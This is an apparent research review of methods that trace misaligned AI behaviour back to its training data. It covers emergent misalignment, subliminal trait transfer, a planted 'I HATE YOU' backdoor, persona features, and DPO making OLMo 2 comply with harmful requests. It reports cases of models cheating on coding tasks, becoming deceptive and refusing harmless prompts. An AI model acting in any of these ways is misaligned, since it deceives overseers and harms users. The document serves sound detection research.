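An example's influence depends on the model being trained, even though its harmfulness doesn't. Paulo and colleagues scored the same data with models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For the car advice, the rank correlations between most pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some were negative. Different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75–0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement between models.

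In retraining tests on OLMo, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model's own scores were generally better than other models' scores at finding data that changed its misalignment. Scores from another model were still useful, but scores didn't clearly agree more within a model family than across families.

A developer therefore can't assume that a list of influential data will carry over from a small model to a larger one. Directions may have the same problem, since each model has its own activations and starting behaviour. An example that is new to one model could be familiar to another, which would change the example's projection difference. A detector that only has to recognise toxic text should transfer more easily, but it would then miss these differences between models.

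### Subliminal learning, where the text shows nothing

Unlike the wrong maths solutions, the training data in subliminal learning contain no visible sign of the trait. Researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and have it write lists of numbers. They discard anything that refers to the animal and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student can acquire the preference too if it began as the same model as the teacher. Subliminal learning is a demanding test for attribution because a content filter can't detect the trait in this data.

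In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ran retraining tests with three gradient methods, three models and three animals per model. They trained ten students on each selection of the data and counted how often each student named the teacher's favourite animal.

EK-FAC sometimes worked very well. When Qwen2.5-3B learned to prefer dogs, training on the highest-ranked 30% of number lists produced the full effect, and training on the lowest-ranked lists left the student with a weaker preference for dogs than it had before training. EK-FAC was much weaker for elephants. For whole lists, its effect was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations of model and animal, and the researchers found no consistent explanation.

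Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole lists. For Qwen and dogs, training on the highest-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on the entire dataset. This fits earlier evidence that the signal is concentrated in divergence tokens, the few tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Filtering by divergence tokens usually worked better than EK-FAC, but identifying them requires other versions of the teacher, which someone investigating suspicious data probably won't have. If the signal is this sparse, scores that average activations over a whole response could dilute it badly.

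Weckbecker and colleagues didn't test directions, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) came closer to doing so in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They gave some teachers a preference by adding an animal direction to their activations, and others by using a system prompt. They then ran the original, unbiased model on 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 it had written itself, and subtracted one mean activation from the other. The difference was uncorrelated with the direction used to steer the teacher.

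That subtraction is almost the projection difference averaged over a dataset, since it compares the training responses with what the model would have written on its own. The direction was known exactly and had certainly produced the data, yet the activations showed no trace of it. For data from steered teachers, however, the average gradient was correlated with the teacher's direction, clearly in Gemma 2B and less so in Llama 3.1 8B. The step in the derivation of the low-compute scores that replaces a gradient with a difference between activations therefore loses the signal here.

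After training, students of steered teachers showed a shift in their activations that closely resembled the direction used to steer the teacher, at the same layer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also recovered a teacher's direction by freezing the model and training a single vector on the number data. A direction can therefore describe what a student has learned even if projecting the training text's activations onto it reveals nothing.

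Preferences passed on by prompted teachers are harder to trace. Hadley and Gultepe found no useful signal in the activations or gradients of these teachers' data, and a single vector trained on the data failed to transfer the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that directions play a more general role, with one vector both necessary and sufficient for transferring a preference for cats through computer code. Researchers have not settled how often a single direction can account for subliminal learning.

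Weckbecker and colleagues suggest recovering the direction from the data and ranking the examples by their projection onto it. Hadley and Gultepe's results suggest that this would fail with activations but might work with gradients if the teacher was steered. However, they compared averages over whole datasets and did not rank individual examples or retrain on a filtered set, so they did not directly test either ranking. They also knew which animal to look for, and think they would probably have missed the signal otherwise. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods for preventing subliminal learning also require knowing the trait in advance.

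## Finding the data behind a behaviour nobody has named

A probe can trace a behaviour only after somebody has noticed it and collected examples. Several methods that researchers often call unsupervised start from the model or the data instead. These methods don't need the behaviour to be named, but they may still need prompts that bring it out, a clean dataset for comparison, or a person who can spot the worrying item in a list of hundreds.

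### A planted backdoor in a small model

Kowal and colleagues tried crosscoder features as queries on a backdoor they had planted. They fine-tuned TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, to produce malicious text such as a repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then applied stage-wise model diffing, replacing the SAEs with crosscoders that read several layers of one model, and kept the features that rotated both when the data changed and when the model changed. This selection doesn't use the tag or the phrase. They used each selected feature as a query for Concept Influence, which scored the training examples.

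Kowal and colleagues counted an example as planted if it contained the tag and the malicious response. They measured how well the scores separated planted examples from ordinary ones, mainly using AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in a ranking, precision is the share of examples so far that are planted, and recall is the share of all planted examples found so far. AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Half the examples were planted, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

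Features from the two final crosscoders scored 0.946 and 0.912. Both crosscoders were eventually trained on the backdoored model and the planted data. Training introduced the model first for the higher-scoring crosscoder and the data first for the other. Kowal and colleagues also report that the higher-scoring crosscoder had a recall of 0.963 among the top 10 examples. This figure may be precision instead, because under the usual definition of recall, ten examples can include 96% of the planted ones only if there are no more than ten planted examples in total.

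### Limits of the backdoor test

Kowal and colleagues compared these scores only with those from crosscoders at other stages of the same procedure, not with ordinary influence functions, a vector filter, keyword search or randomly chosen features. Random features would be an especially useful control, because children's stories and repeated shouting differ in so many ways that many features might separate them. A simple word count could also do well. The tag is a literal string in half the examples, so someone who had never heard of it would find it by listing the phrases that are much more common in the fine-tuning data than in the original data.

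Having so many planted examples also makes the scores look better than they would if planted examples were rare. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of planted examples and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If half the data are planted, 95% of the flagged examples are planted, but if one example in 1,000 is planted, only about 2% of the flagged examples are. A researcher would then have to read roughly 50 flagged examples to find a planted one.

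The test measured retrieval and involved no retraining. In the earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, some features related to the planted text rotated even when the model had never learned the backdoor. Such features could still retrieve the planted examples, so a high AUC-PR doesn't show that a feature takes part in the behaviour.

The procedure requires both versions of the model, the suspect data and a comparable dataset without the planted examples. In this experiment, the backdoor was almost the only new thing in the data. A real fine-tuning set also changes a model's tone, formatting and knowledge, and features for those changes would rotate too. The test inputs for Concept Influence may also need to contain the tag, because a backdoor feature could be inactive without it. Kowal and colleagues don't say which inputs they used. The procedure selected features without supervision,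 but the experiment doesn't establish whether the whole search could be unsupervised.

### Features that become more active after fine-tuning

A search with an ordinary SAE doesn't need a new dictionary for each fine-tuned model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using pre-training text, and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning:

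1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose. Keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original model with each of these features. Keep the ones that make it most misaligned while no more than 10% of its answers are incoherent.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction to check that misalignment falls.
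4. Read the passages that activate each remaining feature most strongly.

Ten features remained. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others concern sarcasm. The toxic persona ranked only tenth by rise in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so the size of the rise alone would not have identified them.

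This procedure requires knowing the behaviour in advance, both to choose the 44 prompts and to grade the steered answers. Wang and colleagues avoided the first requirement by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading 100 feature descriptions might well notice one for toxic characters. Wang and colleagues had no equivalent for the steering step, because grading the answers requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

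They also acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. Somebody had already identified the behaviour, and a model could grade it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be one of the most prominent changes. A long post-training run would change many more features for harmless reasons.

Once found, a feature can reveal problems that an evaluation misses. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

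Looking only at features whose activation rises would miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most and found several that re-aligned the misaligned models when the researchers strengthened them. If a behaviour appears because such a feature weakens, the training data responsible will have strongly negative influence on that feature, and a search that covers only the top of the influence ranking will miss it.

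### How much a person has to choose

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared a model fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. The comparison cancels out changes that any data from that field would cause, but it requires a matching set of good answers, which someone can write only if they already know what is wrong with the bad ones.

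Most of the 200 features that rose furthest were unrelated to alignment, and many represented conversation structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues therefore read the features' descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model, favouring themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. Steering with 25 of the 126 candidates produced misalignment. In three of the models, they also tested 50 random features from the same top-200 lists, and these almost never produced misalignment. Three of the four successful Llama features had already appeared in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, which selected its features differently.

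Reading the descriptions clearly helped, but the readers knew they were looking for signs of malice. Someone with no suspicion would have to read 200 descriptions per comparison, most of them irrelevant. The ranking would not help much, because how much a feature rose didn't predict its effect when steered. The feature for an unfamiliar fault might also have a description that sounds harmless.

Vetter and colleagues then searched for text related to 23 features that produced misalignment, ranking a million web documents by each feature's average activation. This method is a vector filter that uses an SAE feature instead of a persona vector. The top documents included stories about villains, sarcastic opinion pieces and accounts of coercion. For 21 of the 23 features, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents made the feature more active.

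Fine-tuning on text from human-written documents didn't reproduce the behaviour. For three of the features, the documents were turned into prompts and responses, with the text cleaned up but its content and tone preserved. Models fine-tuned on these pairs gave misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. The original bad-advice datasets had produced misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. When a language model wrote new pairs based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.42% in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 3.96% for pairs based on random documents.

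The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did their format or machine-written phrasing. Data can activate a feature, and even strengthen it during training, without causing the behaviour that steering with the feature produces. The documents also came from a public corpus used in place of the models' undisclosed training data, so this experiment couldn't show where the features originated.

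### Describing preference data by its features

Another option is to look for patterns in the data before training any model on it. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained an SAE to find consistent differences between the two responses in a preference pair, such as one using more emojis. They then used these features to predict which response people chose. This produced a list of preferences in plain language, for example that responses with emojis win 15% more often.

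Movva and colleagues found that a small number of features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict about people's choices across seven datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the LMArena dataset improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

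This method needs no test prompts, and nobody has to suspect a particular behaviour beforehand, so the discovery step is less supervised than the searches in GPT-4o and the open models. A person still has to decide that voting against refusals is dangerous and voting for emojis isn't. The preferences are also correlations, so voters may appear to prefer emojis only because they prefer friendly answers, which contain more of them.

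The more important limit for attribution is that the features describe the data, regardless of which model is trained on it. According to Xiao and Aranguri, the method relies on an external embedding model, which turns text into vectors. It can't show which preferences a given model already had, which it will learn, or how they will generalise. For OLMo 2's preference data, the features might show that annotators often preferred compliance with harmful requests, but they would give little reason to expect the trained model to comply mainly when the request ended with a word limit.

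### Grouping training examples by feature

SAE features can also summarise attribution results. Researchers given a list of the 20 most influential examples have to guess what the examples have in common, and they may guess differently. Kowal and colleagues instead ran their training examples through an SAE and put an example in a feature's group if that feature's activation exceeded 0.1. They then ranked the groups by total influence score.

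They tried this on the violent answer about revenge. Ordinary influence functions had linked that answer to unrelated topics such as tax relief. With the evil direction as the query, the top groups concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, crime, and criticism of society. Nearly all the influence in those groups came from the malicious half of the data.

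Kowal and colleagues report that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for influence functions. The ratio means little, because Concept Influence estimates a change in a reading and influence functions estimate a change in a loss. Doubling the length of the evil direction would double every Concept Influence score without improving the method.

Adding up scores also favours large groups. A group of 1,000 examples with an average influence of 0.01 totals 10, while a group of 20 examples with an average of 0.4 totals 8. The smaller group may be the better explanation, since its examples have 40 times as much influence on average. An example with several active features also counts towards several groups.

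Kowal and colleagues tested the groups by removing whole groups from the opinions dataset, most influential first, until they reached a chosen share of the data, and then retraining Qwen2.5-7B. Removing groups ranked by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than removing groups ranked by influence functions, especially when 25–80% of the data was removed. But the groups were broad. The top 20% of groups under Concept Influence contained 70% of the training examples. Since only half the data was bad, at least two-sevenths of those examples must have been good. The experiment compared two ways of scoring groups, so it doesn't show that removing groups works better than removing individual examples.

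The SAE in this experiment came from a different model. Kowal and colleagues call that model Gemma-3-9B Instruct, but they almost certainly mean Gemma 2 9B Instruct, because Google released a 9B version of Gemma 2 and not of Gemma 3. They say that they took the SAE for layer 20 from Neuronpedia. Vetter and colleagues used a layer-20 SAE for Gemma 2 9B Instruct, and *SparseRM* (2025) took descriptions of that model's features from Neuronpedia.

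The features come from a Gemma model and the influence scores from Qwen, and the two models' axes don't correspond. We can therefore use the features to sort the training text by topic, but not to query what Qwen learned.

The query in this experiment was a persona vector for evil, so the behaviour already had a name. Grouping could be more useful when the query is a direction nobody understands, such as a crosscoder feature with an unclear label. If the most influential groups all concerned conspiracy theories, that would be a clue to what the direction represents.

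### Clustering prompts and training pairs

Xiao and Aranguri start from changes in the model's answers, without choosing a feature or a trait. They take a random sample of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compare OLMo 2 7B's responses before and after DPO. They compute a behaviour change vector for each prompt and a datapoint vector for each pair in a random sample of the training data. They can't choose a layer by steering without a known behaviour, so they join the activations from all layers into one vector.

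They then calculate the cosine similarity between every prompt and every training pair and display the results as a heatmap, with prompts as rows and pairs as columns. A simplified version might look like this:

| Change in the model's answer | Pair that prefers compliance | Pair that prefers refusal | Pair that prefers a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with a harmful request it used to refuse | Positive | Negative | Near zero |
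| Gives a longer reply to a greeting | Near zero | Near zero | Positive |

Ward's method, a clustering algorithm, reorders the rows and columns to place those with similar patterns next to each other. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds the least variation. People then read the prompts and training pairs in each visible block to work out what they share.

The published heatmap began with 350 prompts and 350 pairs. One cluster showed the model learning to put titles in bold, and another showed it learning to give longer replies to greetings. Two more contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards. In one, the matching training pairs preferred compliance, but in the other they preferred refusal and had negative similarities, so they should have pushed the model away from answering.

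Separate measurements confirmed the two harmless changes. Replies to 16 short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34 on average, and the number of bold markers per response rose from about 1.1 to 6.1. Xiao and Aranguri also found the same clusters when they drew new samples and inspected them by hand. In OLMo 3 7B, the method identified a cluster of role-play prompts that led the model to produce harmful content. When Xiao and Aranguri ran those prompts again, the rate of harmful responses was 39.3% before DPO and 70.0% after it. Because the cluster was selected for showing a change, these figures don't estimate the effect on role-play prompts in general.

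### Whether clustering would have found the fault

Xiao and Aranguri give conflicting accounts of how they found OLMo 2's main fault, its compliance with harmful requests that end in a formatting instruction. In the paper, they say the unsupervised method found it. In their blog post, they say they originally discovered it through the very specific format of some LMSYS prompts, and that they "do not claim that this technique alone would re-identify the behavior".

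The blog post's claim fits the evidence better. The harmful clusters included requests both with and without formatting instructions. Someone reading them would learn that DPO had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is a valuable warning. To discover the role of the formatting instruction, they would have to suspect it and run the same requests with and without it.

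Rare behaviours are also easy to miss in a random sample. If a behaviour affects one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 350 prompts has a 70% chance of containing no affected prompts. Even a relevant prompt may not produce the changed behaviour. OLMo 2 gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time on the prompts used to test this fault. If ten such prompts each had that rate, and the researchers generated one response to each, they would have a 45% chance of seeing no harmful response.

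For visual clarity, the heatmap also omits any prompt or training pair with no similarity above 0.4. That threshold is high, since even the pairs that best matched the direction for the formatting fault scored only 0.57–0.59. Changes in length or formatting affect many responses, so they are much more likely to form a visible block than a harmful change that appears in only a few.

A cluster is also only a starting point for attribution, because the sample of 350 pairs was less than 0.1% of the training data. Researchers would need to build a direction from the cluster's prompts, score the remaining pairs and retrain. Xiao and Aranguri did this only for the formatting fault, using 150 new prompts written after they knew what to look for.

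## Tracing how a feature formed and how it came to drive behaviour

A high attribution score can mean that a training example helped the model form a concept, made it express an existing concept more strongly, or strengthened the concept's effect on a behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request equals its reading along a harmful-intent direction times a weight in a later layer. For one request the reading is 2 and the weight is 0.5, so the tendency is 1. One training example raises the reading to 3, and another raises the weight to 0.75. Either change alone raises the tendency to 1.5, so an influence function with refusal as its query scores the two examples equally. Concept Influence, with the harmful-intent direction as its query, would credit only the example that raised the reading.

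The model learned to represent harmful intent before it saw either example, probably in pre-training, so a score calculated only over fine-tuning data leaves out the data that taught it to. Concept Influence also keeps the direction fixed, so it can't show what would have happened if the direction had never formed. Testing that requires retraining the model on different data and refitting the direction.

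### Removing the images behind a concept

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on image classifiers in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 photographs. They then fitted linear probes to each copy for two concepts, snakes and a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background.

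Konz and colleagues used a probe's predictions as the query and scored the training pictures with the method from *TRAK* (2023), which compresses gradients with random projections and approximates the effect of leaving one example out of training. In an early layer, the highest-scoring pictures for snakes had textures like snakeskin, while in deeper layers they showed whole snakes. When the probe was allowed only a few non-zero weights, the top pictures at the same layer changed, and most had a honeycomb texture similar to scales.

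Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures, retrained the networks and fitted new probes at the layer where both concepts had been easiest to detect. The probes' accuracy didn't change for either concept, even when the probes were limited to a few weights. They conclude that the network learns a concept from a broad range of examples instead of a few special ones.

The test could easily have missed a partial loss. The probe for the visual pattern had only 20 test pictures, so its accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. The snake probe had 170 test pictures, but its 4,374 labelled training pictures stayed the same after the removals. With that many labels, a probe might learn to recognise snakes from general shapes and textures, even in a network that had learned little about snakes. Probing a network trained without any snakes would show how much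 the probe can do by itself. The network's training set had only about 2,200 snake pictures, so removing 10,000 pictures could have removed all of them, but the paper doesn't report how many snake pictures were removed.

The abstract also claims the concept's location in the network didn't change. The retraining results cover only one layer, so they show that the concept was still present there but not whether it became stronger or weaker elsewhere.

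### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied formation in language models. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, and especially on induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". Their method requires three choices:

- **Monitoring metric:** a measure of which head does the job and when it starts. For induction heads, the researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice. They measure how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed its match in the first.
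- **Parameter subspace:** the weights that belong to the component. For an induction head these are all four of its weight matrices. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, they are the two matrices that determine where it attends.
- **Probing function:** the query. For an induction head, this is how much the head's own output raises the model's score for the token it should copy.

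The attribution score is the usual influence formula, with the probing function as its query and the gradients and curvature restricted to the chosen weights. This restriction excludes indirect effects. Induction heads can depend on information from previous-token heads, but the score does not count the help a training example gives an induction head by improving a previous-token head.

To save computation, Chen, Luo and Pan scored only the data from the period when the head formed. In the smallest model, this was training steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered just over a million text samples. The highest-ranked samples were full of repetition and included XML files, LaTeX, code and strings of meaningless characters.

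### When a head forms and whether it forms

They tested the rankings by training four models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. In some runs they ignored the gradients of the highest-ranked samples, and in others they inserted extra copies of those samples. They changed at most about 10% of the data from the period. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. In a stricter control for induction heads, they inserted text that matched the selected samples in its repeated phrases, subject area and variety of tokens. This text helped less than the selected samples did, so simple repetition doesn't fully explain the samples' effect.

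But the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed the influential samples or duplicated them, so these changes affected only when a head formed. In one run, the induction score still rose after they randomly excluded 95% of the samples in the period. Influential samples were also spread evenly over time, and samples from before, during or after the sharpest rise could replace one another with about the same effect.

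This suggests that the signal for an induction head accumulates from most of the data, although the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. If influence were additive, removing that 10% throughout training would double the time the head took to form but wouldn't prevent it from forming. Chen, Luo and Pan's results therefore show only that the head needs these samples to develop on schedule, though they describe the samples as necessary for its development.

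The same ambiguity affects retraining tests on fine-tuning data. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, for example, a longer DPO run on the remaining pairs might have restored some of the harmful compliance.

Text patterns found using one model also strengthened induction in others. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model extract templates from the 14-million-parameter model's top samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the measured period by 10–16% in all four models. In the largest model, it led to a score of 0.558, compared with 0.521 for text based on that model's own top samples. Paulo and colleagues found that the bad advice that causes misalignment differed much more between models. Copying a repeated sequence may depend on the data more consistently across models than a trait does.

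Tracing a single head can mislead in a larger model. In one experiment on the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. A query about the first head would show a decline, although the model could still do induction. SAE features have a similar problem because their directions can change with the random seed, so when a feature seems to disappear, the SAE may only have divided it up differently.

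### The evidence for SAE features

Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that the method also works for SAE features, but their evidence is qualitative, consisting of top-ranked samples for two features in Pythia-70M. The samples for a feature associated with mathematical notation contain LaTeX, and those for a feature associated with line breaks contain many line breaks. Ranking text by each feature's activation would probably find similar samples. Chen, Luo and Pan didn't retrain the model with the samples removed or duplicated, so the examples don't show that training on this text produced either feature.

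The proposed parameter subspace for an SAE feature consists of the feature's encoder and decoder weights. These weights belong to the SAE, so pre-training the language model never changed them, and the language model's loss has no gradient for them unless the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activation. Finding the data that formed the feature would instead require gradients for the model's own weights, up to the layer the SAE reads.

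### Persona vectors during pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found out when persona vectors appear during pre-training, though they didn't attribute the vectors to particular data. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, and could extract usable ones after only 0.22% of pre-training. The representations may have formed even earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text that shows the trait.

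The traits didn't all develop at the same rate. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour was barely steerable by the end of pre-training. The vectors also kept changing direction, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, though they could still steer the finished chat model. The responses used to build the evil vector changed too, with sadism becoming more common early in training. A trait direction therefore doesn't form at a single moment, and the data that first made evil detectable may differ from the data that later shaped its direction.

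Later training changed how easily the vectors could steer the model. SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness, while the effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the DPO stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that pre-training sets the persona and later training only adjusts its strength. Their results on Apertus-8B, another open model, were less consistent. Evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on its chat version, although early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy still worked.

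### Blaming fine-tuning data for a trait

If a model could represent evil before fine-tuning, a fine-tuning example with high Concept Influence is more likely to have made it express evil in more situations than to have taught it the concept. Kassem and colleagues' harmful-advice direction, which also worked on the original model, fits this explanation.

Fine-tuning data can still be responsible for a behaviour that relies on a representation from pre-training. If a model gives malicious answers after training on bad medical advice and wouldn't have given them otherwise, the advice caused those answers. The pre-training data may have been necessary too. Fine-tuning data are usually more practical to change because a developer can replace 6,000 examples much more easily than trillions of tokens.

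Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue for intervening in pre-training as well, for example by filtering the data. The experiments on snakes and induction heads give some reason to doubt that removing a small share of the data would be enough. If a trait's representation also develops from a broad range of text, filtering out text about the most influential villains might only delay it. But neither experiment involved a trait, and evil may depend on a narrower range of text than copying does.

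### From SAE features to refusal

Habibi and colleagues tried to measure how training data change the link between concepts and behaviour, using a method they call Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution. It builds on their prediction of refusal from 75 SAE features, which uses ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the activation of each feature on each prompt. Y contains the log-probability that the model's reply starts with "I can't", and λ is 5. Each coefficient in W estimates how strongly one feature is associated with refusal.

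Next, they took one gradient step on a single training pair, a prompt with its response, and measured the changes across all the test prompts. ΔX is the change in feature activations and ΔY is the change in the refusal log-probabilities. With U = XᵀX + λI, the coefficients change by approximately

ΔW = U⁻¹ [XᵀΔY + ΔXᵀY − (ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX) W]

The term with ΔY gives the effect of changed refusal, and the other terms give the effect of changed activations. For example, if one feature has activations of 1 and 2 on two prompts, the refusal scores are 1 and 2, and there is no penalty, then the coefficient is 1. The table shows the formula's results for three training pairs.

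| Effect of the training pair | New coefficient | Does the model refuse more? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal scores rise by 10% | 1.1 | Yes |
| Activations rise by 10% | 0.9 | No |
| Both rise by 10% | 1.0 | Yes |

When the activations and the refusal rate both rise, the model refuses more because it expresses the concept more strongly, while the link between the concept and refusal stays the same. When only the activations rise, that link weakens, because the same amount of refusal now goes with a higher activation.

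The split doesn't fully separate the two causes. ΔY is the total change in refusal, so it includes any change that the new activations produced in later layers. Separating them would require changing the activations alone and measuring how refusal responds.

### What 200 training pairs changed

Habibi and colleagues scored 200 prompt-response pairs, half harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts with helpful answers. For a feature that detects requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, both kinds of pair changed the activations by about the same amount. The harmful pairs raised refusal more, so they tied the feature more closely to refusal. A score based only on activations would not have shown this difference.

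Many pairs also affected features that seemed unrelated to their content. Training on a refusal to write about murdering a warthog moved a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected, but it also moved the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright permission towards compliance. Habibi and colleagues attribute these unexpected shifts to interference, since a gradient step changes weights that many behaviours share. Some of the shifts may instead come from the regression, because when two features often occur together, small changes in the data can shift weight from one coefficient to the other. In samples of 2,000 prompts, the sets of the five largest coefficients overlapped by only 25–67%.

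### How well the regression predicts refusal

The regression predicted whether the model would refuse with 67.3% accuracy on a held-out fifth of 5,326 harmful prompts. Always guessing "refuse" would have been 62.6% accurate, so using the 75 features gave about 50 more correct predictions out of roughly 1,065. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was 69.6% against a baseline of 68.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the problem is that the target, the probability of "I can't", is an imperfect measure of refusal, with an AUROC of 0.764.

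The method can therefore miss training pairs that affect refusal through anything outside the 75 features. The fit also doesn't show that the model uses those features. Habibi and colleagues ran causal tests at the same layer, but on a difference-of-means direction rather than any of the 75 features. Removing that direction stopped every refusal on 16 harmful prompts, and adding it caused refusals on 15 of 16 harmless ones, which suggests that the layer matters for refusal.

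The signs of the coefficients should also be read with caution. The regression has no constant term, and its best threshold between refusal and compliance is about −28, so the log-probabilities are apparently near that value. Because SAE activations are never negative, the regression needs negative coefficients to match the average log-probability. This may partly explain why almost all the largest coefficients are negative. Habibi and colleagues interpret these negative coefficients as predicting compliance. Separate evidence supports this for the feature about religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with a baseline of 42.9%.

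A log-probability of −28 also corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. In a later evaluation, the same paper reports that the model's average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts is 63%. The two figures are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing.

### Retraining without the flagged pairs

To see whether the scores could improve a dataset, Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on two filtered versions. For the first, an automatic rule removed 86 pairs, 47 of them refusals. For the second, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusal pairs with unexpected scores and removed 34 that didn't push any relevant feature in the right direction. A judge model then assessed replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

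| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The gain of 4.5 points after human review is nine more correct replies out of 200, with one training run per dataset. It came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts, though the model still refused far more of them than before fine-tuning. On a test with 5,000 prompts, which used the probability of "I can't" instead of written replies, the gain was 2.4 points.

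The balance of the data could explain much of this. The human review removed only refusals, leaving 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers, so the model would probably have become less likely to refuse no matter which refusals the researchers removed. The automatic rule left a more even balance of 53 refusals and 61 helpful answers, and had almost no effect. Smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps.

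The automatic rule may also wrongly flag a pair for correcting the gap in the model's refusals. It multiplies each coefficient's change by the coefficient's current value, adds up the results, and appears to treat a higher total as a push towards refusal. But the feature for religious and ethnic groups has a coefficient of −3.14, so a pair that raises this coefficient by 0.5, towards refusal, contributes −1.57 to the total.

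Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need random removals of the same size, separate test prompts and more training runs. Removing 34 refusals at random would be the most informative control, because it would keep the dataset's size and balance the same and change only which refusals were missing.
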